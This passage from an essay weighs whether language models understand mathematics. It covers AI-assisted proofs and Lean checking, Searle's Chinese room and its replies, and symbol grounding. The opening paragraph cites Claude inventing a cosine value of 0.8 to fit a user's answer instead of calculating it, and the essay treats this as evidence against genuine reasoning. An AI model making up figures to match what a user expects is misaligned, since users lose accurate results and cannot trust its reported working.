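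Missing self-knowledge does not count against understanding addition either. Someone can know why 36 + 59 is 95 but know little about how they calculated it, because the first is knowledge about numbers and the second is knowledge about themselves. Claude's explanation was correct about the numbers, but this is only modest evidence of understanding, because the model could have learned to produce the same sentence by imitation.

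The invented cosine is more damaging. If reasoning requires taking one's premises to justify the conclusion, as Boghossian holds, then the model was not reasoning towards the user's answer when it chose 0.8 to fit it. But the fault is that the model didn't calculate the cosine, and self-knowledge would not fix that, just as a student who knowingly made up the figure would be no closer to knowing the cosine.

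## Mathematical intuition and research-level proofs

A reader cannot tell from written working alone whether a model calculated a cosine or made it up, but a computer can check every step of a sufficiently detailed proof, whether a person or a model wrote it. Checking a proof, however, doesn't explain how anyone finds one. Mathematicians often credit intuition, a sense of which statements are true and which approaches will work.

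Mathematicians can have a good intuition for why a statement is true without being able to prove it. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that he understands pretty well why this is true. If the primes are scattered roughly at random, as they seem to be, there should be thousands of ways to write a million as the sum of two primes, and a large even number with none would be astonishing. Many mathematicians have had this understanding for about a century, but it is of limited help in finding a proof, which needs techniques powerful enough to make the argument about randomness rigorous.

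Intuition can also suggest that a theorem of a certain kind ought to exist before anyone can state it. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026) describes a theorem of his that took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was sensing that "something like" it should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express. One of those definitions later helped him solve a classical problem in his field. He contrasts "official math", the formal system of axioms and deductions, with "secret math", the mental techniques people use to extend it.

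### Checking and finding

About a hundred years ago, David Hilbert defined a formal proof as a list of statements. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives the definition, in which every statement on the list must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier statements by one rule:

from A and A ⇒ B, write B

To check a line "B" in a formal proof, one looks for two earlier lines, "A ⇒ B" and "A". The checker needn't know what A and B mean, so this is strictly rule-governed symbol manipulation. Mathematicians almost never write proofs this way by hand. Lean, a programming language for proofs, has a richer logic, but its checker applies fixed rules to symbols in the same way.

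Finding a proof is like playing chess, where the rules determine which moves are legal but not which are good. Suppose a proof takes 30 steps, with ten plausible moves at each step and only one that works. There are 10³⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try. Someone who picked the right move half the time would need about a billion attempts on average, and someone who picked it nine times in ten would need about 24. Better judgment can therefore save more work than a very large increase in speed.

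Those figures apply only if a failed attempt gives no clue about where it went wrong, but Lean can provide one. The model proposes all or part of a proof, and Lean either accepts it or reports which line fails and what remains to be proved. The model then revises its proposal. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't*, built such a system, which solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. If a checker flagged every wrong move immediately, the 30-step proof would take at most 300 tries. Unlike a wrong carry, which ruins a long sum, an occasional wrong line would do little harm because the checker would report it.

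Lean rejects invalid steps in a proof but not pointless ones. A model trying to prove that two expressions are equal could keep adding 1 to both sides forever, and Lean would accept every line. So the model must judge which approaches are promising, or try so many that poor judgment hardly matters.

### What models proved in 2026

Early reports of AI solving open problems often turned out to be less than they seemed. Gowers (2026), in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, recalls that in many cases the model had noticed an answer that was already in the literature. By May, though, he had seen ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produce PhD-level research in about an hour, with no serious mathematical input from him. Much bigger results followed:

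| Date in 2026 | Result | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Erdős's unit distance conjecture is false | Counterexample |
| Early August | A non-sofic group exists | Example |
| Early August | Multicolour Ramsey numbers grow superexponentially | Example |
| 8 September | The Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down | Example |
| 6 October | The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is true | Proof |
| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis is true | Proof |

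OpenAI's models produced all of these except the last, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved with Claude. The October result was one of hundreds that OpenAI released together. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377, while Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) counts 706. In *Mathematics and AI* (2026), the Oxford computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg reports that a model given a single prompt can now solve some problems that she had tried and failed to solve. The prompt tells the model to keep trying, check its results and build a Lean certificate.

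The unit distance problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n, and the model found arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows. Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* includes a reader's comment that people may have missed the counterexample partly because they thought the conjecture was true. If so, their intuition about what was true made them worse at choosing what to try.

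The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that ζ(s) is zero only where the real part of s is 1/2, apart from some well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros determine how regularly the primes are spread. If no zero has a real part above θ, the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is wrong by at most about x^θ. When θ is 1/2 and x is 10²⁰, the error is at most about ten billion, in a total of over two billion billion primes. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that no zero has a real part above some θ that is less than 1. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from this weaker one.

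Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. The communities also confirmed that the theorem matches the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts had already vetted. That comparison is necessary because a checker cannot determine whether a formal statement expresses the intended mathematics, as the mathematician Najib Idrissi points out in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026).

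### Where the ideas came from

Number theorists have analyzed the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine reports that it uncovered hidden connections between old concepts, whereas many had expected such a proof to need new ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

Claude's work on the full hypothesis began in the summer, when a member of staff asked it to attempt the problem, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). The attempt failed, but Anthropic says that Claude built on decades of earlier research to raise the share of zeros that mathematicians can prove to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. This was a long way from a proof, because a single zero off the line would refute the hypothesis.

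Alpöge described the later work in a letter quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The proof derives from Stepanov's argument for a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. In outline, to limit the number N of solutions to an equation, one builds a polynomial that has a zero at every solution, repeated m times at each. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so N is at most d/m. The repeats make the limit strong. One detects them by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

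Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified "toy" setting and guided the work to the corresponding real one. There, he and Claude looked to theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, for a substitute for repeated zeros. They considered applying many lifts in a chain, and Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum over the primes up to X. Alpöge thought this line would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", though he also asked what else the length could be.

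This is the best-documented case of a model having what mathematicians would call good intuition. Alpöge works for Anthropic, but he is specific about which steps were his. It would help to know how many other suggestions Claude made, since one excellent idea is less impressive if it came among many bad ones.

None of these results can simply have been recalled, because no proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed to recall. But a model could have recalled every technique in the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and still discovered how to combine them, much as someone adding in columns combines remembered sums. A Lean certificate confirms that the combination works, but does not indicate how the model found it.

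### Are models especially good at counterexamples?

When Gowers wrote in August, almost all of the models' most famous results were examples or counterexamples. He doubted that they had a special talent for these, partly because the category is hard to define. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Written out in full, his theorem begins by asserting that a certain number N exists:

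there is an N such that, for every odd n ≥ N, there are primes p₁, p₂ and p₃ with p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = n

If a statement holds for every n beyond some N, then N logically refutes the claim that the statement has infinitely many exceptions. Nobody calls N a counterexample, because all the difficulty lies in proving the statement for every n beyond it. Most research also involves looking for things that may not exist, such as a stronger statement that is easier to prove. A talent for existence statements should therefore help with proofs too.

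Gowers thinks that models are good at certain ways of searching, and that many examples can be found in these ways. To find an object with some property, one can try a stock of standard objects, or choose an object at random and show that it will probably work. Wide knowledge and many attempts help with both methods. One can also leave the object unspecified, start proving that it has the property, and work out from the proof what the object must be like. This requires a sense of whether the work is making progress, which Gowers calls a "nose". He suspects that models have less of it than people.

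Gowers's evidence was informal. Experts who studied the new solutions often concluded that the approach was not very novel and that a suitable colleague could have found it with a small hint. When Gowers discussed open problems with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, it often reported that it had reduced the problem to a much narrower question. He stopped finding this encouraging after it had happened five times without obvious progress.

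The results of October and November are proofs about every zero of the zeta function, so models' greatest successes are no longer mostly examples. Gowers's explanation for that pattern has held up better than the pattern itself, since a synthesis of well-known ideas from different places is what one would expect from wide knowledge and many attempts.

### Judgment, memory or search

Goldberg considers memory a "key ingredient", because models have taken in all of past mathematics and no person can. This explains why a model might connect two techniques even if no single specialist knows both. But a good library contains the same techniques without connecting them, so a model must also have some way to select which ones to combine.

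The volume of search also matters. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano describes using AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23 and matched it on 36. He noted that an expert with enough time might have obtained any one of these results. The advantage came from attempting so many problems. But in the 30-step example, a billion attempts are enough only if the searcher already picks the right move half the time. Search alone therefore cannot explain long proofs, and a model that succeeds must have at least moderate judgment about what to try.

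That judgment is uneven. After the unit distance result, Pradipta Mitra gave GPT-5.5 a couple of small open problems from his own old papers on network algorithms, and it could not solve them (*LLMs and Napkin Problems*, 2026). Presumably few people have worked on those problems, so the model may have had less relevant material to draw on.

Gowers gives two reasons why a "nose" might not develop just from making models larger. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so they rarely show how anyone chose between approaches. A model that can search a great deal also has little need to search efficiently. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because people learn to choose well between approaches mostly by doing mathematics, and models also learn by doing when developers train them with rewards for solving problems. Gowers himself suggests penalising models in training for exploring too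 many dead ends.

He also proposes giving weaker models, partly shielded from the mathematical literature, a carefully designed set of problems and seeing what the solved ones have in common. If the models rely mostly on memory, shielding should make them solve far fewer problems. One could separately limit the number of attempts to see how much depends on search. Without such tests, the published successes are consistent with all three explanations. Whatever leads a model to try one lemma before another counts as intuition under the narrow definition, learned sensitivity to patterns, even if it is a poor guide.

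Gowers would accept that models had caught up if one produced a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. The problem is to find the largest number of points one can choose in a many-dimensional grid, with three positions in each direction, so that no three lie in a line (lines may wrap around the edges). The solution greatly improved the previous bounds, using a method unlike anything Gowers had thought of trying. The quasi-Riemann proof seems to fall short of this standard, since its ideas were well known. Williams reports that the Riemann proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet what new ideas it contains.

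### Solving and understanding

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal issued a declaration, which Tao (2026) published on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that models can solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating those problems as a benchmark. In their view, the goal is understanding, and solving a problem is only a proxy for it. The proxy worked while people could rarely solve a hard problem without coming to understand it.

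Failed attempts at a proof can also produce understanding that the finished proof would not. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He wrote down the cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125) and took differences between neighbours, then differences of the differences. After three rounds, only 6s were left. He went on to discover that doing this with nth powers always ends in a constant equal to 1 × 2 × … × n.

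Bessis thinks mathematicians are partly to blame for the trouble because they rewarded difficult theorems and gave almost no credit for definitions or explanations. Idrissi mostly agrees, and says that if an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years, he wouldn't be satisfied until he understood why the answer was true. After a huge proof by cases, he might still look for a structural argument. But he doesn't accept that all theorem proving is a proxy for understanding, since just knowing that a statement is true can be enormously valuable. The Oxford mathematician András Juhász, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), argues that the aim should be to increase public knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI make the discoveries.

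The Riemann proof has so far given people knowledge with very little understanding. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people should be able to share and follow a proof, so that they can check it without trusting anyone.

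These complaints are about what *people* understand. They don't show that whatever found the proof lacked understanding, just as an illegible manuscript doesn't show that its writer was confused. Mathematicians judge each other's understanding by the ideas in their proofs, without examining each other's brains. Whatever found this proof saw that a chain of theta lifts could stand in for repeated zeros, and how long the chain should be, which is evidence of understanding by that standard. Alpöge also reports that the method extends easily to the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which covers a family of related functions. A trick that a search found by luck would be less likely to extend that way.

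But a proof records only the route that worked, so an idea found after a million blind variations can look the same on the page as one that came from insight. The unreadable draft also counts somewhat against the model, because someone who grasps an argument can usually pick out its main points. Idrissi finds that models spend paragraphs on elementary details and mention the key point only in passing, and he has seen little evidence of them building theories. A model could understand an argument and still explain it badly, but finding the right concepts is central to what Bessis and Idrissi value. Tao distinguishes a theorem's first proof from its "right proof". Finding definitions that made the Riemann hypothesis easy to prove in a few pages would be much stronger evidence of a model's understanding than producing 17 million correct lines.

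## The argument that symbol manipulation is never understanding

Lean's checker can verify a proof without understanding what the theorem is about, because it only matches symbols against rules. The philosopher John Searle argued that no computer understands anything just by running a program, however good its output. If he is right, this is true of a language model too, whatever sums or proofs it produces.

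### The room

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responded to programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People who are asked whether he ate the hamburger know that he didn't, although the story never says so. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, using stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle objected to "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands the story and that the program explains how people understand it. He did not object to "weak AI", which treats such programs as tools for studying the mind.

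To test this view, Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself. He knows no Chinese and sits in a locked room, where he receives three batches of Chinese writing. He follows English instructions for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which ones to return. The people outside call the batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", and they call what he returns "answers". With good enough instructions, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. To the people outside, they look as competent as the answers he gives to questions about English stories, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. Since he does everything the computer does, he concludes that the computer understands nothing of the stories either.

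Searle applied the same reasoning to arithmetic. A computer that receives "2 plus 2 equals" will type "4", but in his view it has no idea that "4" means 4. He likewise held that his desk adding machine can calculate but understands nothing. He accepted that understanding comes in degrees, since he could follow stories in French better than in German, but he put the computer's understanding at zero.

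### The premises

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out the argument in steps:

1. Programs are formal. They specify operations on symbols by shape alone.
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things.
3. Form by itself neither makes up content nor is sufficient for it.

Therefore, programs neither make up minds nor are sufficient for them.

The first premise means that a rule such as "print a 0, move one square to the left and erase a 1" works the same way whatever the 0s and 1s stand for. The Chinese room supports the third premise, because Searle has the entire program and still doesn't know what the symbols mean.

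Searle's conclusion, which is narrower than people often suppose, is that nothing can understand *solely* because it runs a certain program. He accepted that machines can think, because he regarded the brain as a machine that does. He considered it an open question whether only living tissue can think. He added a fourth premise, that brains cause minds, and inferred that an artificial mind would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's.

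### The replies

Philosophers still disagree about whether the argument is sound, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. Replies to the argument challenge different steps in it.

**The whole system understands.** On this reply, the man is like a computer's processor, and the whole system of man, rulebook, notes and symbols understands Chinese. If so, the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that nothing in the room understands it, and the room doesn't support premise 3. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

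But a process inside a person can do things that the person cannot. Jack Copeland's example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that parts of the brain solve tensor equations when someone catches a cricket ball. David Cole argues that the program might create a separate mind. Suppose that the room also answers questions in Korean, and that the Chinese and Korean answers express different memories and opinions and deny any knowledge of the other language. Neither set of opinions is Searle's. If running the program creates any understanding, it doesn't belong to him, so his ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that there is none. Searle replied that good answers are the only reason to believe in this extra understanding, and that whether they are enough is the question at issue. He is right about that. The systems reply shows only that something other than Searle could understand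 Chinese, not that anything does.

**A robot body would supply meaning.** A computer with cameras and arms would be connected to actual hamburgers. People who give this reply can accept premise 3, because they rely on more than a program. Searle pointed out that this concedes his main claim. He then imagined himself inside the robot. The camera's signals reach him as more Chinese symbols, and the symbols he returns move the arms, but he knows neither fact. Jerry Fodor objected that a man passing symbols along is the wrong kind of connection, and that its failure doesn't show that every connection would fail. Many philosophers now sympathise with some version of the robot reply. Whether it helps the case for language models depends on how words get their meaning.

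**A simulated brain would understand.** This reply rejects premise 3. It holds that a program that reproduced every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain would surely have the right form for understanding. Searle responded by imagining a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he was now relying only on the intuition that plumbing doesn't understand, and no longer on knowledge of his own mind.

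A case in the encyclopedia counts against this argument. Surgeons replace the failing neurons of a man called Otto, one at a time, with artificial ones that Searle operates by radio according to a program. Each does exactly what the old neuron did, so Otto's behaviour never changes. If he stops understanding at some point, it is hard to say when or why.

Searle's more general answer was that simulating something does not duplicate it. A simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and simulated digestion doesn't digest a pizza. However, a simulated calculation produces a real answer. Searle's examples don't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like digestion or calculation.

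**We judge other people by behaviour too.** This objection is a charge of double standards more than an attack on a premise. Searle replied that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know they do. He agreed that we would credit a robot with understanding if it behaved just like a person, but only until we learned that a program explained its behaviour.

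The encyclopedia raises the difficulty that natural selection works through behaviour, so understanding would give no advantage if a creature without it could behave in all the same ways. Searle could reasonably reply that evolution had only brains to work with, and that understanding may be how brains produce the behaviour, even if a program could produce it differently. But he must then accept that no test of behaviour could show whether something understands.

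Critics also object to premise 1, because a running program is a physical process, even if a program lying on a shelf is purely formal. In David Chalmers's parody of the argument, recipes are formal, form is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. Searle accepted that real computers have physical effects, such as heat and humming. But he thought supporters of strong AI could not appeal to such effects, because they hold that the hardware doesn't matter.

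A running program determines which states of a machine cause which others. This pattern of causes is physical, even though silicon or water pipes could equally well carry it. Searle recognised that symbols in a running machine cause the next step, but he thought they had no other causal power. He may have been right, but the fact that programs are formal does not prove it.

### Networks without a rulebook

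Searle's room resembles Schank's hand-written programs much more than it resembles a neural network. In *Could a Machine Think?*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) held that Searle's argument, even if sound, would not apply to networks like the brain. Such a network turns one list of numbers into another. Manipulating symbols by rules is only one skill it may or may not learn.

Searle gave two answers. The first was that a serial machine, working step by step, can compute anything a parallel network can, so the man in the room could do the network's calculations by hand. The second was the Chinese gym, a hall full of people who speak only English, each doing the job of one part of the network. The gym gives correct answers in Chinese, but nobody in it understands them.

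If the man were running a language model, his rulebook would contain instructions for arithmetic and a very long table of weights. Llama 3 8B has about eight billion weights and uses nearly all of them for each token. If he did one multiplication every ten seconds and never slept, one token would take him about 2,500 years. He would understand the multiplications but learn no Chinese from them. The instructions for multiplying and adding are as formal as instructions for matching characters, so premise 1 applies to a language model as much as to Schank's programs.

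The two rulebooks still differ in one important way, which is what their instructions refer to. In the original room they refer to words, so the man can pick up the character for hamburger and see that he knows nothing about it except its shape. A model's instructions refer to individual numbers, most of which don't stand for any word. The "Texas" that Lindsey and colleagues swapped for "California" inside Claude 3.5 Haiku was a pattern of activity. No instruction mentions that pattern, so the man could calculate with it indefinitely without noticing it. His failure to find any meaning is therefore weaker evidence than it was in the original room, much like failing to find meaning by watching a single neuron.

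According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Andy Clark made a similar distinction. He agreed with Searle that Schank's program knew nothing about restaurants, but thought Searle was wrong about networks, which have much finer working parts. This does not refute premise 3. The weights and the input completely determine the Texas pattern, so it is formal too. Searle can still ask why a pattern of numbers should be *about* Texas any more than a squiggle is.

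Churchland and Churchland were not persuaded by the gym argument, because no neuron in a brain understands English, although the whole brain does. A brain has 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, so a faithful gym would also need at least 10¹⁴ people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. They thought we should presume that such a gym, if someone could assemble it, would be a slow, odd brain that thinks. Searle allowed that an enormous gym might have mental features that its members lack, but he said these would have nothing to do with computation, because one man could do the same computation alone.

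Copeland finds a fallacy in this. If a man simulates a network and doesn't understand Chinese, it doesn't follow that the network doesn't, since two systems can compute the same thing and differ in other respects. But if the network understands because of something the man's hand calculation lacks, such as working in parallel, then Searle was right that the program alone is not sufficient. Anyone who thinks that a language model understands *because of its program* has to say that the man's calculation, taken as a whole, understands too.

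That is hard to believe at 2,500 years per token, but the slowness may be misleading us. Daniel Dennett argues that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that responds too slowly cannot fend for itself. Tim Maudlin disagrees, and has the better argument about understanding. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

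### The luminous room

The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese. Their complaint was that premise 3 assumes nearly everything that he set out to prove. To show how such an argument can go wrong, they imagined a critic of James Clerk Maxwell, who suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic reasons as follows:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
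2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves neither make up luminance nor are sufficient for it.

Therefore, electricity and magnetism neither make up light nor are sufficient for it.

To support the third step, the critic describes a man moving a magnet up and down in a dark room. The magnet produces electromagnetic waves, as Maxwell's theory predicts, but the room stays pitch-black because the magnet moves too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, for anyone to see them. The critic can't imagine how a moving magnet could produce light, and wrongly treats this as evidence about what light is.

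Searle replied that the cases differ. Physicists explain light by the effects of electric and magnetic forces, and in 1864 they still had a lot to learn about those forces, whereas the 0s and 1s of a program have no undiscovered physical properties. He also considered premise 3 a logical truth and tried to show that denying it leads to absurdity. He imagined getting bored in the room and deciding that the symbols stand for chess moves, while someone at the window reads them as stock-market predictions. He said that nothing in the symbols could determine which meaning the system was then producing.

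This shows less than he thought, because people can misread something that has a definite content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a photograph of Alan Turing, which is still of Turing even if someone takes it for another man. So the fact that symbols can be read in other ways doesn't prove that no reading is correct, though something has to make one of them correct. For the photograph, that is presumably its connection with Turing.

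The luminous room therefore leaves premise 3 unproved but doesn't refute it. Maxwell had a theory that explained how light behaves, and those who reject premise 3 need a comparable account of how form could produce content.

### What the argument means for intuition

If Searle's argument works, it works against every program, because a person could in principle carry out any program by hand without understanding the result. That includes the school method of addition, rotation on circles, partial rules that together produce 95, and whatever led Claude to suggest a chain of theta lifts. So showing that a model has intuition, in the sense of learned sensitivity to patterns, would not answer Searle. It would be a better answer to Dreyfus, who objected that explicit rules cannot capture skill.

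If the argument fails, following only formal rules does not prevent a system from understanding. A model could then understand addition whether it added by the school method or by rough estimates.

### Rapaport's defence of syntax

The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport offers the sort of account that critics of premise 3 need, which he calls syntactic semantics. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a system understands a word by linking it to a concept, which is itself a structure of symbols. On theories of this kind, "kiwi" might get its meaning from links to "bird" and "flightless", and "flightless" from a link between "not" and "able to fly". These links are relations among symbols, so they are syntax. If Rapaport is right, the man's matching of squiggles fails to produce understanding because it has too little structure, not because it is formal.

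Searle argued that symbols have only the meaning that someone outside the system gives them. A related worry is that the same relations among symbols could fit more than one subject, much as a map without place names could fit more than one island. If so, something outside those relations must connect at least some of the symbols to the things they stand for.

Rapaport compares the room with Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and learned language from letters that her teacher spelled into her hand. The comparison is imperfect because Keller also felt water running over her other hand while her teacher spelled "water". Rapaport's defenders can answer that this sensation reached her brain as nerve signals, which gave her more internal states to link together. Searle would have difficulty objecting, since he dismissed the robot's camera signals as merely more symbols. He would have to say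 that brains do something special with their signals, and he admitted that science knows little about how brains produce mental states.

Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, thinks we should judge models' intelligence by their output, because we judge people's by what they say and do and not by how their neurons fire. If a model satisfied demanding judges, he thinks it wouldn't matter that there was only "donkey work" inside, a phrase he takes from Turing. He does not claim that current models are intelligent. His argument is a good reply to anyone who dismisses a model because it "just" predicts tokens, since one could equally say that a brain just fires neurons. But it doesn't answer Searle well, because he stipulated that the room's output was perfect and still denied that there was any understanding.

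Rapaport also describes how a program's output can mislead people. A user pretending to be Hamlet talked to Eliza, a chatbot from the 1960s that relied on repetition and canned responses. Eliza happened to repeat an earlier remark at a fitting moment, which gave the user a new idea about the play. Rapaport thinks the reaction revealed more about the user than about Eliza.

### Understanding without consciousness

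In later work, Searle described the room as an argument about consciousness. One response is to deny that understanding requires consciousness. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi argue in *Understanding without Consciousness* that critics of language models confuse meaning with the experience of meaning. When mathematicians defined the concept of a group, it had consequences that none of them had thought of, so its meaning went beyond anything in their minds. They conclude that a system that responds to such relations and adjusts to context understands them, whether or not it feels anything. Their examples include a model that translates an unpublished poem into another language. They compare thinking with dancing, which people can do well while barely aware of their movements.

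They support this with a speculative claim that words in a text follow the statistics of certain quantum particles, but say their argument doesn't depend on it. They concede that language models ultimately manipulate symbols by formal rules, and that one could legitimately reserve the word "understanding" for conscious beings. They even agree that Searle's original room doesn't understand Chinese, because its rulebook is too primitive to model the language.

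That last concession is difficult to maintain. Searle said that his argument didn't depend on the details of Schank's programs. If a primitive rulebook couldn't produce a native speaker's answers, he could replace it with a model's weights, and they would then have to say that the room understands. The example of groups is also weaker than it looks. A textbook contains the definition of a group, with all its undiscovered consequences, but understands nothing. They can reply that a textbook doesn't respond to context, but then they are using responsiveness to context to justify the word "understanding", and the independence of meaning from minds adds little to their case.

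A bigger problem is that the man in the room is fully conscious but doesn't know what the Chinese symbols mean. Showing that understanding doesn't require consciousness would therefore not weaken premise 3.

Some philosophers do think that the two are inseparable. Terry Horgan holds that a state can be genuinely about something only if it has a felt character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an odd case that tests this view. Someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7, and you say "12", but you consciously experience hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. You answered the question you were asked, which suggests that your understanding didn't depend on the experience. Horgan could insist that you misunderstood, and that some unconscious process in your brain supplied the 12.

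Dennett thinks that Searle confused the claim that form cannot produce meaning with the claim that form cannot produce *awareness* of meaning. Only the second concerns what it is like to understand. If the two claims are separate, the numerals a model uses to add 36 and 59 could mean something without the model being aware that they do.

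## Whether a model's words and numbers mean anything

Someone who knows no Chinese could not learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each entry would lead to more Chinese words, never to anything outside the book. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this example in 1990 to introduce the symbol grounding problem, which is how a machine's symbols could mean something in themselves and not just to the people who read them. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Harnad asked whether the symbols have meaning, while Searle asked whether the machine understands anything. Harnad thought his problem could be solved.

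### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and begins answering one of the islanders, imitating the other. It can use the word "coconut" appropriately, but nothing it learned from the cable would help it pick out a coconut from a pile of objects.

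Bender and Koller think that a model trained only on text is in the same position. Their argument is narrower than Searle's because it applies only to machines that have learned from text alone. Researchers have been divided over it. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

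The octopus clearly lacks something. Whether it lacks *meaning* depends on where words get their meaning from, and philosophers have several theories about that.

### Words with a history

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) opens with ants at a picnic whose trail through the sand happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a friend taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this.

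Luke may have read only one sentence about Peano, a mistaken one, and his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. He couldn't tell the two men apart, but he still refers to Peano when he uses the name. According to the theory Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s, this is because he learned the name from people who learned it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano himself. What a word means can also depend on experts. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches and calls an elm a beech has said something false, because "beech" means the tree that experts call a beech.

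If this is right, the octopus argument is wrong about what a model learns from. The words in its training text have histories that connect them to things, whether or not the model can trace those histories. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's "Peano" refers to Peano if the model belongs to the community that uses the name, but they don't claim to have shown that it does. To make the idea plausible, they imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns language entirely from a screen that responds to his brainwaves. Most people would accept that Izzy refers to Peano when he uses the name. But Izzy is a person who writes "Get me out of here!" and presumably means it, so we may be willing to include him in the community because of something that a model lacks.

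If a model's words lack meaning, the most likely reason is that the model lacks intentions. Kripke thought that a speaker who learns a name has to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words mean nothing without such intentions and that models don't have them. In their main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that what Sita said is false, even though her listeners would naturally choose a reading of the sentence that is true. What she meant by "bat" therefore depends on what she had in mind. If a model has nothing in mind, they argue, nothing determines which kind of bat its sentence is about.

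Millière and Buckner describe two replies from philosophers who think models don't need intentions. Koch proposes that a model's design takes the place of intentions, because developers build models to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp holds that people can pass on a name's reference by repeating the name mechanically. These replies work best for names that already exist. Models can also make up names, such as labels for the parts of a picture they have just drawn with keyboard characters, and these names have no earlier use that could supply their reference.

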